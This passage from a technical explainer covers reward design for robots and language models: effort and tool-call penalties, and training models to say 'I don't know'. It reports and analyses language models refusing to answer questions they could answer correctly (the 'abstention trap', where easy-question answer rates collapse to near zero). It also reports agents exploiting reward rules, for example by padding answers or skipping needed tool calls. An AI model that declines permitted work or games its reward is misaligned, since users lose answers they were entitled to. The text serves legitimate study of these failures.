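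Sharing results can make a test worthwhile when a machine testing alone would lose too much. Suppose 100 robots have the same kind of button and a single repair fixes all of them. With the earlier numbers, a robot working alone does best to test every 100 steps and loses 20 points on average. If the robots take turns and share their results, one of them should test every 10 steps. Each robot then presses a broken button once every 1,000 steps, and its average loss falls to 2 points.

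## Charging for effort after the task is learned: walking robots and reasoning models

Motors use electricity and web searches cost money, so designers can't always get an agent to act by dropping the penalty for effort. They can, however, postpone the penalty until the agent has learned the task. An agent that already walks or answers questions correctly loses reward if it stops, so it mostly learns to waste less.

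### Why a legged robot stands still

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, to follow speed and turning commands. The robot lost reward for deviating from the commanded velocity and for effort, such as torque and joint speed. It moved unnaturally when the effort penalties were low and stood still when they were high, because standing was "already a good local minimum", meaning that any small change in behaviour lowered its total reward.

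A standing robot earns less than zero because it is penalized for ignoring the command and for the effort of holding itself up. But it avoids the larger effort penalty for moving, so standing is the equivalent of the idle policy. Suppose standing loses 1 point per second for ignoring the command. A clumsy early gait loses 0.6 for following the command badly and 0.8 for effort, or 1.4 in total, so standing is better at first. A practised gait loses only 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.5 in total, so a robot that keeps standing has failed to learn a better policy.

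### Raising the cost during training

Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every cost except the one for the task itself by a factor $k$, which starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration:

$$k \leftarrow k^{0.997}$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1. After $j$ iterations the factor is $0.3^{(0.997^j)}$, which is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The same factor scaled the disturbances in the simulation. The stated purpose was to let the robot learn the objective first and the constraints afterwards. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing a starting value low enough to prevent the robot from standing still, and a designer can check whether it does so in the first hundred iterations.

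In the example, the clumsy gait earns more than standing while $k$ is below 0.5, which gives the robot about 184 iterations to improve. If it still walks clumsily after that, standing becomes the better choice again.

A designer can avoid this deadline by tying the penalty to the agent's skill. In *GeCCo* (2025), a controller for legged robots, the penalty scale starts at zero and rises with the difficulty level. The robot moves up a level after completing at least ten stages in an episode and down a level after completing fewer than five, so its penalties fall if it gets worse. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) trains an electric vehicle's controller in fixed phases. The weight on energy is zero in the first four, while the controller learns to steer, stop and recover from disturbances, and 0.3 in the fifth.

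ANYmal's final controller used less effort than the best earlier one and followed commands more accurately. Average torque fell from 11.7 to 8.23 newton-metres and mechanical power from 97.3 to 78.1 watts. But the earlier controller was hand-designed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

### Comparing schedules

A more direct test comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They compared agents that faced the full reward from the start with agents that first learned from the task reward alone. The full reward was

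$$(1-w) \times \text{task reward} + w \times \text{behaviour reward}$$

where the behaviour reward covers things like effort and jerky motion. In the two-stage version, $w$ stays at zero until progress on the task levels off, and then rises to its final value.

On four tasks with a simulated robot arm and a final weight of 0.25, the two-stage version raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot, the average rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. On twelve other simulated tasks, including walking, that penalized acceleration, the average task score rose from 0.419 to 0.594. These results come from three runs per setting. In one of the twelve tasks, spinning an object with a finger, the ordinary agents learned nothing, while the two-stage agents scored close to perfect.

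The exact timing mattered little. Switching to the effort penalty after 250,000 steps was somewhat worse than switching later, but still clearly better than penalizing effort from the start. Switching all at once worked nearly as well as switching gradually. This fits the earlier suggestion by Hwangbo and colleagues that many other update rules would probably work.

At a final weight of 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly 0% with or without the two stages. The final weight doesn't affect the first stage, so the two-stage agents had probably learned the tasks and then abandoned them. Agents would do this if the task was no longer worthwhile under the full reward, and postponing the penalty can't fix that.

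Schedules don't always help, even with reasonable weights. Freitag and colleagues cite Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), who found a three-stage schedule largely ineffective for autonomous trucks. Changing the reward also makes old value estimates wrong. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an abrupt change can leave an agent with a policy suited to an intermediate goal. Freitag and colleagues reduce the problem by storing the task and behaviour rewards separately, so the agent can recalculate the total reward for past experience whenever the weight changes.

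### Other reasons to stay put

Reducing the penalty for effort isn't enough if the robot avoids moving mainly because it might fall. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot learning to cross difficult terrain was rewarded only for following speed commands, and it stayed cautious and never crossed. The researchers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. *Agile But Safe* (2024) instead penalizes a robot for standing still when it is far from its goal and facing the wrong way.

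Rewarding a robot only for arrival creates a different problem, an incentive to set off late. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its task reward at the end of the episode for being at the target, and walking brings larger penalties than standing. Discounting makes later penalties count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty postponed by 100 steps counts only 37% as much, while the task reward arrives at the same time either way. Because the task reward was sparse, the researchers added a reward for exploration early in training.

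### Clipping the total reward at zero

Episodes usually end when a legged robot falls, so falling can increase its total reward for the same reason that stepping into lava did earlier. If a robot early in training loses 0.2 points per step and has 100 steps left, it loses 20 points by staying upright. It loses only 1 point by falling if the termination penalty is 1, the value Hwangbo and colleagues used.

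Many later simulators avoid this by setting the total reward to zero at any step where it would be negative. Staying upright then never earns less than zero, so the robot can't gain by falling. The code behind *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) became a common starting point for training simulated robots. LeggedGym-Ex, a later derivative, applies this rule by default through the `only_positive_rewards` setting in its *legged robot config*.

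Clipping also limits what a clumsy attempt costs, which weakens the incentive to stand. But it removes information that a beginner needs:

- If a gait earns 0.3 for the task and loses 0.5 for effort, the robot receives zero. Reducing the effort penalty to 0.4 still gives zero, so the robot gets no credit for the improvement.
- Once a step's total is below zero, further slipping or wasted torque on that step is free.
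- If staying upright would earn zero from now on, falling costs nothing unless the designer adds a separate penalty after clipping. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a four-legged robot, the Go1, with clipped rewards and no such penalty in its main experiments, so the step on which the robot falls gives exactly zero.

The robot can even earn more by concentrating its effort in fewer steps. Suppose two steps each earn 0.3 for the task. If each also has a penalty of 0.3, the total reward is zero. If one has a penalty of 0.6 and the other has none, the total penalty is the same, but the robot receives 0.3 because a step's reward can't fall below zero. A penalty meant to produce smooth motion could therefore encourage jerky motion.

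One alternative is an *alive bonus*, a reward for every step before the episode ends, which *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) discusses along with a termination penalty. Another is to reward low effort instead of penalizing high effort, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) does. In that paper, training multiplies each reward by the probability that the episode continues, which falls when the robot breaks a safety limit. If a step's reward terms added up to −0.3 and the probability fell to one half, breaking the limit would improve the reward to −0.15. Making every term non-negative removes this incentive and, unlike clipping, still distinguishes good steps from bad ones. But a robot that stands still then receives the low-effort reward at every step, so the reward for walking has to be large enough to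 make up for what the robot loses by moving.

### Charging language models for length and tool calls

Language models trained to reason often do more work than a question needs. One small model in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) repeatedly re-examined its reasoning when asked for 1 + 1. After training with a reward for brevity, it answered directly. Text length is measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each one takes computing time. *Tool calls*, such as searching the web or running a program, use additional resources.

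Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a length penalty for a reasoning model. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer of length $\ell$ gets a score based on the shortest and longest in the group:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives $\lambda$, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is negative, and zero otherwise. If the answers run from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, a correct answer with 3,000 tokens receives +0.25, and a wrong one of the same length receives zero. An answer with 9,000 tokens receives −0.5 whether it is correct or wrong. Training adds a weighted version of this score to the reward for correctness.

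When all of a model's answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, which favours the shorter half. This resembles Mountain Car before the first success, when rewards differed only because of the penalty for using the motor. Kimi Team and colleagues found that the length penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength.

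Reducing the penalty may not help with GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method that also compares several answers to each question. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and four of them used four tool calls each while the other four used none. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, the rewards are −0.4 and 0, which GRPO rescales to −1 and +1. With a penalty of 0.01, the rewards are −0.04 and 0, but the rescaled values are the same. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, and in those groups training favours fewer calls however small the penalty is.

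In one setup, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a different length reward that penalizes giving up early with a wrong answer. Correct answers earn from +2 when short down to +1 when long, while wrong answers earn from −10 when short up to 0 when long. But on a question the model can't answer correctly, it does best to write nearly as much as the limit allows.

### Charging only for correct answers

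Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3 if it makes four tool calls, and never without them. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each call carries a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty always applies, making the calls has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model makes none. If the penalty applies only when the answer is correct, the expected reward is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.18, so the model makes all four.

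Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, use a reward of the second kind. They multiply the reward for correctness by a number that falls as the model makes more calls, so wrong answers earn zero regardless of effort. In the version trained with PPO, the multiplier for $m$ calls is

$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls. With $c = 4$, the multiplier is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one and 0.50 for four. Trying in the example is then worth 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, compared with zero for making no calls.

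The researchers also tried adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them. The model then earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly, though the researchers report this only in a footnote and give no figures. In the example, a wrong answer with no calls would then earn 1 + 0 = 1, while making four calls would earn 0.50 + 0.3 = 0.80 on average.

With multiplication, tool use fell but did not disappear. On a set of factual questions, it was lower than with Search-R1, a method that rewards only correct answers.

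| Model and training method | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, multiplied reward | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

On mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy of 36.7% while reducing its code runs per problem from 2.1 to 0.7. The smaller model, however, lost accuracy when trained with PPO.

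The GRPO version compares each correct answer with the fewest calls used in any correct answer to the same question so far. If that number is four, a four-call answer gets the full reward, and trying is worth 0.30 in the example. But if the model once guesses correctly without a call, the reference drops to zero and the multiplier for four calls falls from 1 to 0.50. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the reference drifts as the model's behaviour changes.

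Most experiments in 2026 also found that tool use fell but did not stop. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added Wang and colleagues' efficiency term to a model that checks scientific claims. Calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on two tests. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the question, reports 18% to 25% fewer calls and better answers. In *AdaTIR* (2026), a variant whose reward included a penalty adjusted for difficulty made 0.33 calls per problem on the 2024 AIME and solved 30% of the problems. The limit was one call per problem, so the model skipped the tool on at least two thirds of them.

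Penalizing effort early in training doesn't always suppress it either. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a model to distribute work among other models and tools, and penalized it for using them. The model used more tools early in training and fewer later. One possible reason is that it succeeded often enough from the start for the reward from these calls to outweigh the penalty.

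### What free failures cost

Charging for calls only when the model succeeds leaves the cost of failed attempts out of the training reward. In the example, the model makes 4/0.3, or about 13, calls per correct answer. At 0.1 per call, they cost 1.33, more than the answer is worth. If 0.1 is the real cost of a call, the model loses 0.1 per question on average, while its training reward averages +0.18. At a success probability of 1%, the average training reward for trying would still be positive, at +0.006, although each correct answer would take 400 calls. The model also gains nothing by stopping after two calls when it can tell that the attempt has failed.

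Practice can make trying worthwhile, as it can for the novice robot in the corridor. If practice raised the chance of success to 60%, trying would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, even with the full cost charged for every attempt.

Raising the penalty gradually gives the model time to practise. At a 30% chance of success, four calls are worthwhile as long as the penalty per call is below 0.3/4 = 0.075. If the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 0.1 over 1,000 updates, the model has 750 updates to improve before stopping would earn more. If its success rate reaches 60% in that time, it keeps making calls at the full penalty.

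### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer can also make correctness the only goal and limit the average number of calls. One common method applies a penalty to each call and adjusts it during training. The penalty rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls toward zero when the model stays under it. If the model stops making calls, the penalty drops to zero and making calls becomes worthwhile again. This only helps if the model still tries a call occasionally, because a lower penalty doesn't restore exploration that has already disappeared.

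If the limit is an average of two calls per question, the best policy in the example is to make four calls on half the questions and none on the rest. The table compares the three designs with a penalty that always applies, taking 0.1 as the true loss from each call.

| Rule | Best choice at a 30% chance | Real value per question | Best choice at a 60% chance | Real value per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
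| Full cost from the start | No calls | 0 | Four calls | +0.20 |
| Rising cost | Four calls, then none once a call costs over 0.075 | −0.10, then 0 | Four calls | +0.20 |
| Cost only on success | Four calls | −0.10 | Four calls | +0.20 |
| Average limit of two calls | Four calls on half the questions | −0.05 | Four calls on half the questions | +0.10 |

The limit doesn't depend on what a call is worth, so it allows wasted calls when the chance of success is low and prevents useful ones when the chance is high. It suits cases that impose a real limit, such as a fixed budget or a safety requirement. For comparison with its own method, *SafeExplorer* trains agents with a limit of 0.05, which allows about one fall in 20 episodes. Freitag and colleagues argue that energy use and smoothness have no such natural threshold, and prefer to trade them off against the task.

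A hard cap on each attempt is simpler but riskier. A cap of three calls would make the example question unsolvable, and the model's best policy would then be to make no calls. Kimi Team and colleagues shortened the maximum answer length only in a later phase of training, once the model could reason well.

If effort has a known cost, raising the charge for it over time seems best for an agent that still has to learn the task, because the agent can practice first and is eventually charged for failures too. Charging only for successful attempts works well when most of the wasted effort goes into correct answers, as with the model that deliberated over 1 + 1. A designer could also start with that rule and begin charging for failed attempts once the success rate passes the break-even probability, which is 40% in the example.

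## Language models that learn to say "I don't know"

The reasoning models in the last section could save effort, but they always gave an answer. A model can also decline to answer, or *abstain*. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining is then the idle policy, but it is also the best policy on a question that the model would probably get wrong. Abstaining on a question is a failure to learn only if answering it would have earned more than zero on average.

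### How sure the model should be

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)\,p - L$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. It is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, about 82% for 4.5 and 90% for 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

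Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommend such penalties to reduce *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess, much as an exam without negative marking encourages students to bluff.

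The proposal is to add an instruction to each test question that gives the threshold $t$ and the matching penalty, $t/(1-t)$. (For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper lists 2.) A model can then adjust to the threshold. If the penalty stays hidden, no single level of caution scores best under every penalty. Other researchers have since used the same scoring as a reward during training, mostly with a penalty of 1.

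### A fixed penalty that worked

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Their main test was CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model can answer using retrieved documents. With documents, training cut the wrong answers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The trained model abstained on the remaining 24%.

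For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a reward of −1 for both abstaining and answering wrongly. It answered slightly more questions correctly, 60.3%, but got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. On hard questions that hardly any method answered correctly, this model was wrong nearly every time, while the model with the neutral reward abstained on 84.5%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, $a$. If a wrong answer earns −1, the model should answer when $2p - 1$ exceeds $a$, or equivalently when $p$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$.

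| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The differences between the rows roughly fit the thresholds. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones, so the model mostly gave up bad guesses. Raising it to +0.5 removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. About 63% of the answers lost in that second step would have been correct, which is between the 50% and 75% thresholds.

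The researchers conclude that the neutral reward is best, partly because their measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, scores the model exactly as the neutral reward does. For a user who values an honest "I don't know" at half a point, the last of the three rows would be best.

### Groups without a correct answer

The same reward worked much less well on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly early in training, and accuracy fell. When each update used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on all of them, which the researchers call the "abstention trap".

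Both teams trained with GRPO, the method from the last section that rescales each answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question. The rescaled reward is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take a group of eight in which the model abstains seven times and answers wrongly once:

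1. The rewards are seven zeros and one $-L$, so the average is $-L/8$.
2. Each abstention is $L/8$ above the average, and the wrong answer is $7L/8$ below it.
3. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,L/8$.
4. Dividing gives each abstention an advantage of $1/\sqrt{7} \approx +0.38$ and the wrong answer $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$.

The penalty $L$ has cancelled out, just as the charge for tool calls did, so raising it from 1 to 9 doesn't change the update. The same cancellation happens in every group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, and training favours abstaining in all of them.

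If the single answer is correct instead, its advantage is +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. A rare correct answer therefore raises the chance of answering by as much as a rare wrong one lowers it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this moves the threshold for answering. Once answers are rare, GRPO encourages the model to answer whenever it would be right more than half the time, whatever penalty the designer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should decline a question that it gets right 70% of the time, but GRPO pushes it to answer. When answers are common, the penalty still matters and GRPO pushes the model to decline, so the answer rate on such a question can settle at an intermediate level that depends on the group size.

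This distortion can't explain the trap, because with a penalty of 1 the intended threshold is already 50%. Gao and colleagues attribute the trap to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and they push the model towards abstaining before it has time to improve. Once the model abstains on everything, all eight rewards in each group are 0, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

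That account is incomplete for easy questions. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, most groups that contain any answers contain a correct one, so the updates from that question favour answering. If the model stops answering easy questions too, the updates from hard questions must be affecting its behaviour on easy ones.

### Rewards that depend on what the model can do

KARL's reward for abstaining depends on the group of eight answers. If at least one is correct, a correct answer earns +1 and an abstention gets −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1. Wrong answers get −1 in both cases. The model is therefore rewarded for abstaining only when it has just shown that it can't easily find the answer.

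Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this rule. The other half use a *binary* reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule, which turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions. The last column, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, is the average reward per 100 questions under the fixed rule.

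| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Points under +1/0/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Fixed +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |

Training with KARL earned a higher score under the fixed +1/0/−1 reward than training on that reward did. Training on the fixed reward had therefore not found the best policy for it, so at least part of the model's caution was a learning failure. The result was reversed for the other model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It earned 6.8 points with the fixed reward, abstaining on 83% of the questions, but only 2.1 with KARL, because it gave many more wrong answers. Abstaining on most questions is not in itself a failure when a model knows little.

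Both stages were necessary. Without the second, Llama gave 50.6% correct answers but 31.4% wrong ones. When the first stage used the binary reward for all questions, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

The group is a rough test of what a model knows. If the model gets a question right one time in five, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a group of four, so groups of four led to more abstention and cut correct answers to 32.2%. The rule also ignores the 50% threshold. On that question, a group of eight contains a correct answer 83% of the time, and KARL then treats abstaining as no better than a wrong answer, even though a guess is wrong four times in five. This probably explains why KARL's models gave more wrong answers than those trained with the fixed reward.

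Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the value of abstaining more gradually. Their method works out $\hat p$, the share of correct answers among the attempts in a group, and adds

$$1 - 2\hat p$$

to the advantage of each abstention. Abstaining gains up to 1 when every attempt fails, loses up to 1 when every attempt succeeds and stays the same when half succeed.

Adding the same amount to the reward would make the model learn less from a rare success. Suppose a group has four abstentions, one correct answer and three wrong ones. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.89. Since $\hat p$ is 1/4, abstaining should gain 0.5. Adding this to the reward raises the group's average and standard deviation, which lowers the correct answer's advantage to 1.26. Adjusting the advantage afterwards leaves the correct answer at 1.89. When Pan and colleagues added the amount to the reward,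 accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed reward.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. After a single training run of 20 updates, it did better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets that test abstention. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 made both abstention and accuracy collapse, while multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1 worked, and it's unclear why a weaker correction would do so much harm. The method also can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again, because a group without attempts has no success rate.

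### Why the pull towards the original model disappears

Che and colleagues explain how silence can spread from hard questions to easy ones. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability $r$, and a number $v$ controls the gate:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

At $v = 0$ the model answers half the time, and at $v = -5$ it answers less than 1% of the time. If its answers to a question are correct with probability $q$, reward training pushes $v$ with a force of

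$$r(1-r)\,\bigl[(1+L)\,q - L\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the expected reward for answering. The factor in front of it is small when the gate is almost fully open or closed, because changing $v$ then hardly changes the gate's behaviour.

Training normally includes a second force, which holds the model near its original behaviour. It comes from a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With a penalty weight of $\beta$ and an original gate value of $v_0$, this force is

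$$-\,r(1-r)\,\beta\,(v - v_0)$$

The penalty's pull toward the starting model contains the same factor, $r(1-r)$, so it weakens as the answer rate $r$ approaches zero, even though the model is moving further from its starting point. For a model that at first answers 88% of the time, with $\beta = 0.01$, the pull is 0.005 when the answer rate has fallen to 50% and only about 0.0005 when it has fallen to 0.8%.

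The reason is that this form of KL divergence averages over the current model's own outputs, so once the model almost always abstains, the answers it no longer gives hardly count. Always abstaining loses this model only about 0.02 points per question, far less than guessing on hard questions would. An entropy bonus for varied behaviour fades in the same way. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the original model's outputs, would keep the answer rate above a minimum proportional to $\beta$, but training normally does not reverse it.

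A fading pull doesn't cause a collapse by itself. If each question had its own gate, both forces would fade together and still balance at the right place, with easy questions open and hard ones closed. Che and colleagues prove that, in the class of models they analyse, a collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The questions share a limited confidence signal, so an update on one question also moves the gate for others.
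- The model takes the decision to abstain as an action during training.

Suppose 80% of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a correct answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one earns 0.7. Weighted by how common each kind of question is, the push towards silence is 17 times stronger than the push towards answering. A gate that hardly distinguishes the two kinds will close for both. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which would earn about 0.15 points per question, compared with zero for never answering.

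### A reward curve that looks like progress

In this example, answering every question earns about −2.4 points per question and answering none earns 0, so the average reward rises throughout the collapse. An engineer who watches only the reward sees a curve that climbs and levels off, as it would in successful training.

The rise also slows predictably. When answers are rare, each update moves $v$ in proportion to $r$, and a given change in $v$ changes $r$ in proportion to $r$ as well. The answer rate therefore falls at a speed proportional to $r^2$, so $1/r$ grows steadily. After $t$ updates, the average loss per question is roughly proportional to $1/t$. If it is 0.1 points after 100 updates, it will be about 0.05 after 200 and 0.01 after 1,000.

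With GRPO, the collapse is faster while a typical group still contains several answers, because the loss then falls roughly with $1/t^2$. A common refinement discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones. This makes the collapse faster per update but leaves its speed per sampled answer unchanged, since the discarded groups would have had no effect.

The model can eventually recover, because its rare answers still provide some information about which questions are worth answering, and the gate slowly learns to separate those questions from the rest. But this separation must become large before the gate reopens for easy questions, and it grows only logarithmically with training time. Recovery can therefore take far longer than any realistic training run.

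### Silence on questions the model can answer

To test this on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5. As in the example, 80% of the questions were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a correct answer, and 20% were easy, with at least a 90% chance. The model had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could directly read the probability that it would answer. Their training method subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out GRPO's cancelled penalty as a cause.

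On 500 easy questions that were not part of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000, it was below 0.00002.

When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. Answering with 95% accuracy earns 0.73 points on average under this penalty, so the model failed to learn the best policy when it declined to answer these questions.

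The reward updates from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed those updates and left everything else the same, including the pull towards the original model, the median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. By the end of training, the reward's push on a fixed test batch was exactly zero in the collapsed models but still strong in the control. The pull towards the original model was also practically zero in the collapsed models.

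A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed both the collapse and the recovery. This model abstained more often from the start, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median answer probability collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 more, then returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The average probability reached only 0.65 because the model still declined to answer many easy questions. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within the first ten updates.

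The researchers chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, and the forced choice at the first word separates abstaining from answering more clearly than usual. They did not test models that refuse in their own words. Their results also suggest checking other training runs by making the model answer a sample of the questions it declines and counting how many it gets right.

### Why TruthRL escaped

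TruthRL and TIAR both reduced wrong answers without a runaway rise in refusals. Che and colleagues give two reasons. Both methods use a penalty of 1, so GRPO's shift of the threshold to 50% has no effect, and their training questions may not meet the first condition, particularly if retrieved documents make most of them answerable. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward doesn't prove success, because the average also rises when a model is collapsing.

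The first reason can't be enough, because KARL's fixed reward also had a penalty of 1 and still led to the trap. The second fits the published figures better. Before training, Llama answered 48.8% of the CRAG questions correctly with documents and 43.5% wrongly, so answering earned slightly more than zero on average. On NaturalQuestions it answered 38.7% correctly and 55.3% wrongly, so answering lost reward on average. KARL's first stage helps for a related reason, since an answer can never earn less than an abstention under its binary reward.

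The match isn't perfect. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly before training. After TruthRL training, it abstained on about two thirds of the questions but still answered 24.9% correctly. TIAR's training run lasted only 20 updates, so it may also have ended before a collapse.

The first condition would work against many models at the start of training. Che and colleagues cite a leaderboard that scores answers to difficult questions with +1, 0 and −1. At its launch in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If those models abstain whenever their confidence is below a fixed level, training on similar questions would at first make nearly all of them abstain more often.

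### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The designer applies the threshold only when people use the model, showing the answer if $c$ is above $L/(1+L)$ and "I don't know" otherwise.

To make the reports honest, training uses a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score to a report that equals the true probability. The one they chose is the Brier score. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses $(Y-c)^2$. For an answer that is correct with probability $q$, the average loss is

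$$(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The average loss is smallest when the reported confidence $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is correct. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average loss is 0.21 if the model reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

A model trained on this score alone could improve it by answering badly. With an honest report, an answer that is right 30% of the time still loses 0.21, while an answer that is certainly wrong, reported with a confidence of 0, loses nothing. The full reward therefore includes points for being correct:

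$$2Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

With honest reports, the expected reward is now $1 + q + q^2$, which always rises with accuracy. Any weight above 1 on correctness would have this effect.

Since the model always answers, it can't cut off its own feedback, and every question provides information about its accuracy. When it reports too little confidence, training pushes the report back towards the true value, and that push doesn't fade. However, the score has to vary with reported confidence even below the threshold. When the researchers gave all reports below the threshold the same score, confidence in poor answers fell only as far as the threshold.

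In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a good confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions. The model trained on reports answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible reward, while the model trained to abstain answered none.

The repair also worked on the language models that had collapsed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% over 8,000 updates. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its average Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of easy questions above the threshold, an accuracy of 94% and a Brier loss of 0.05.

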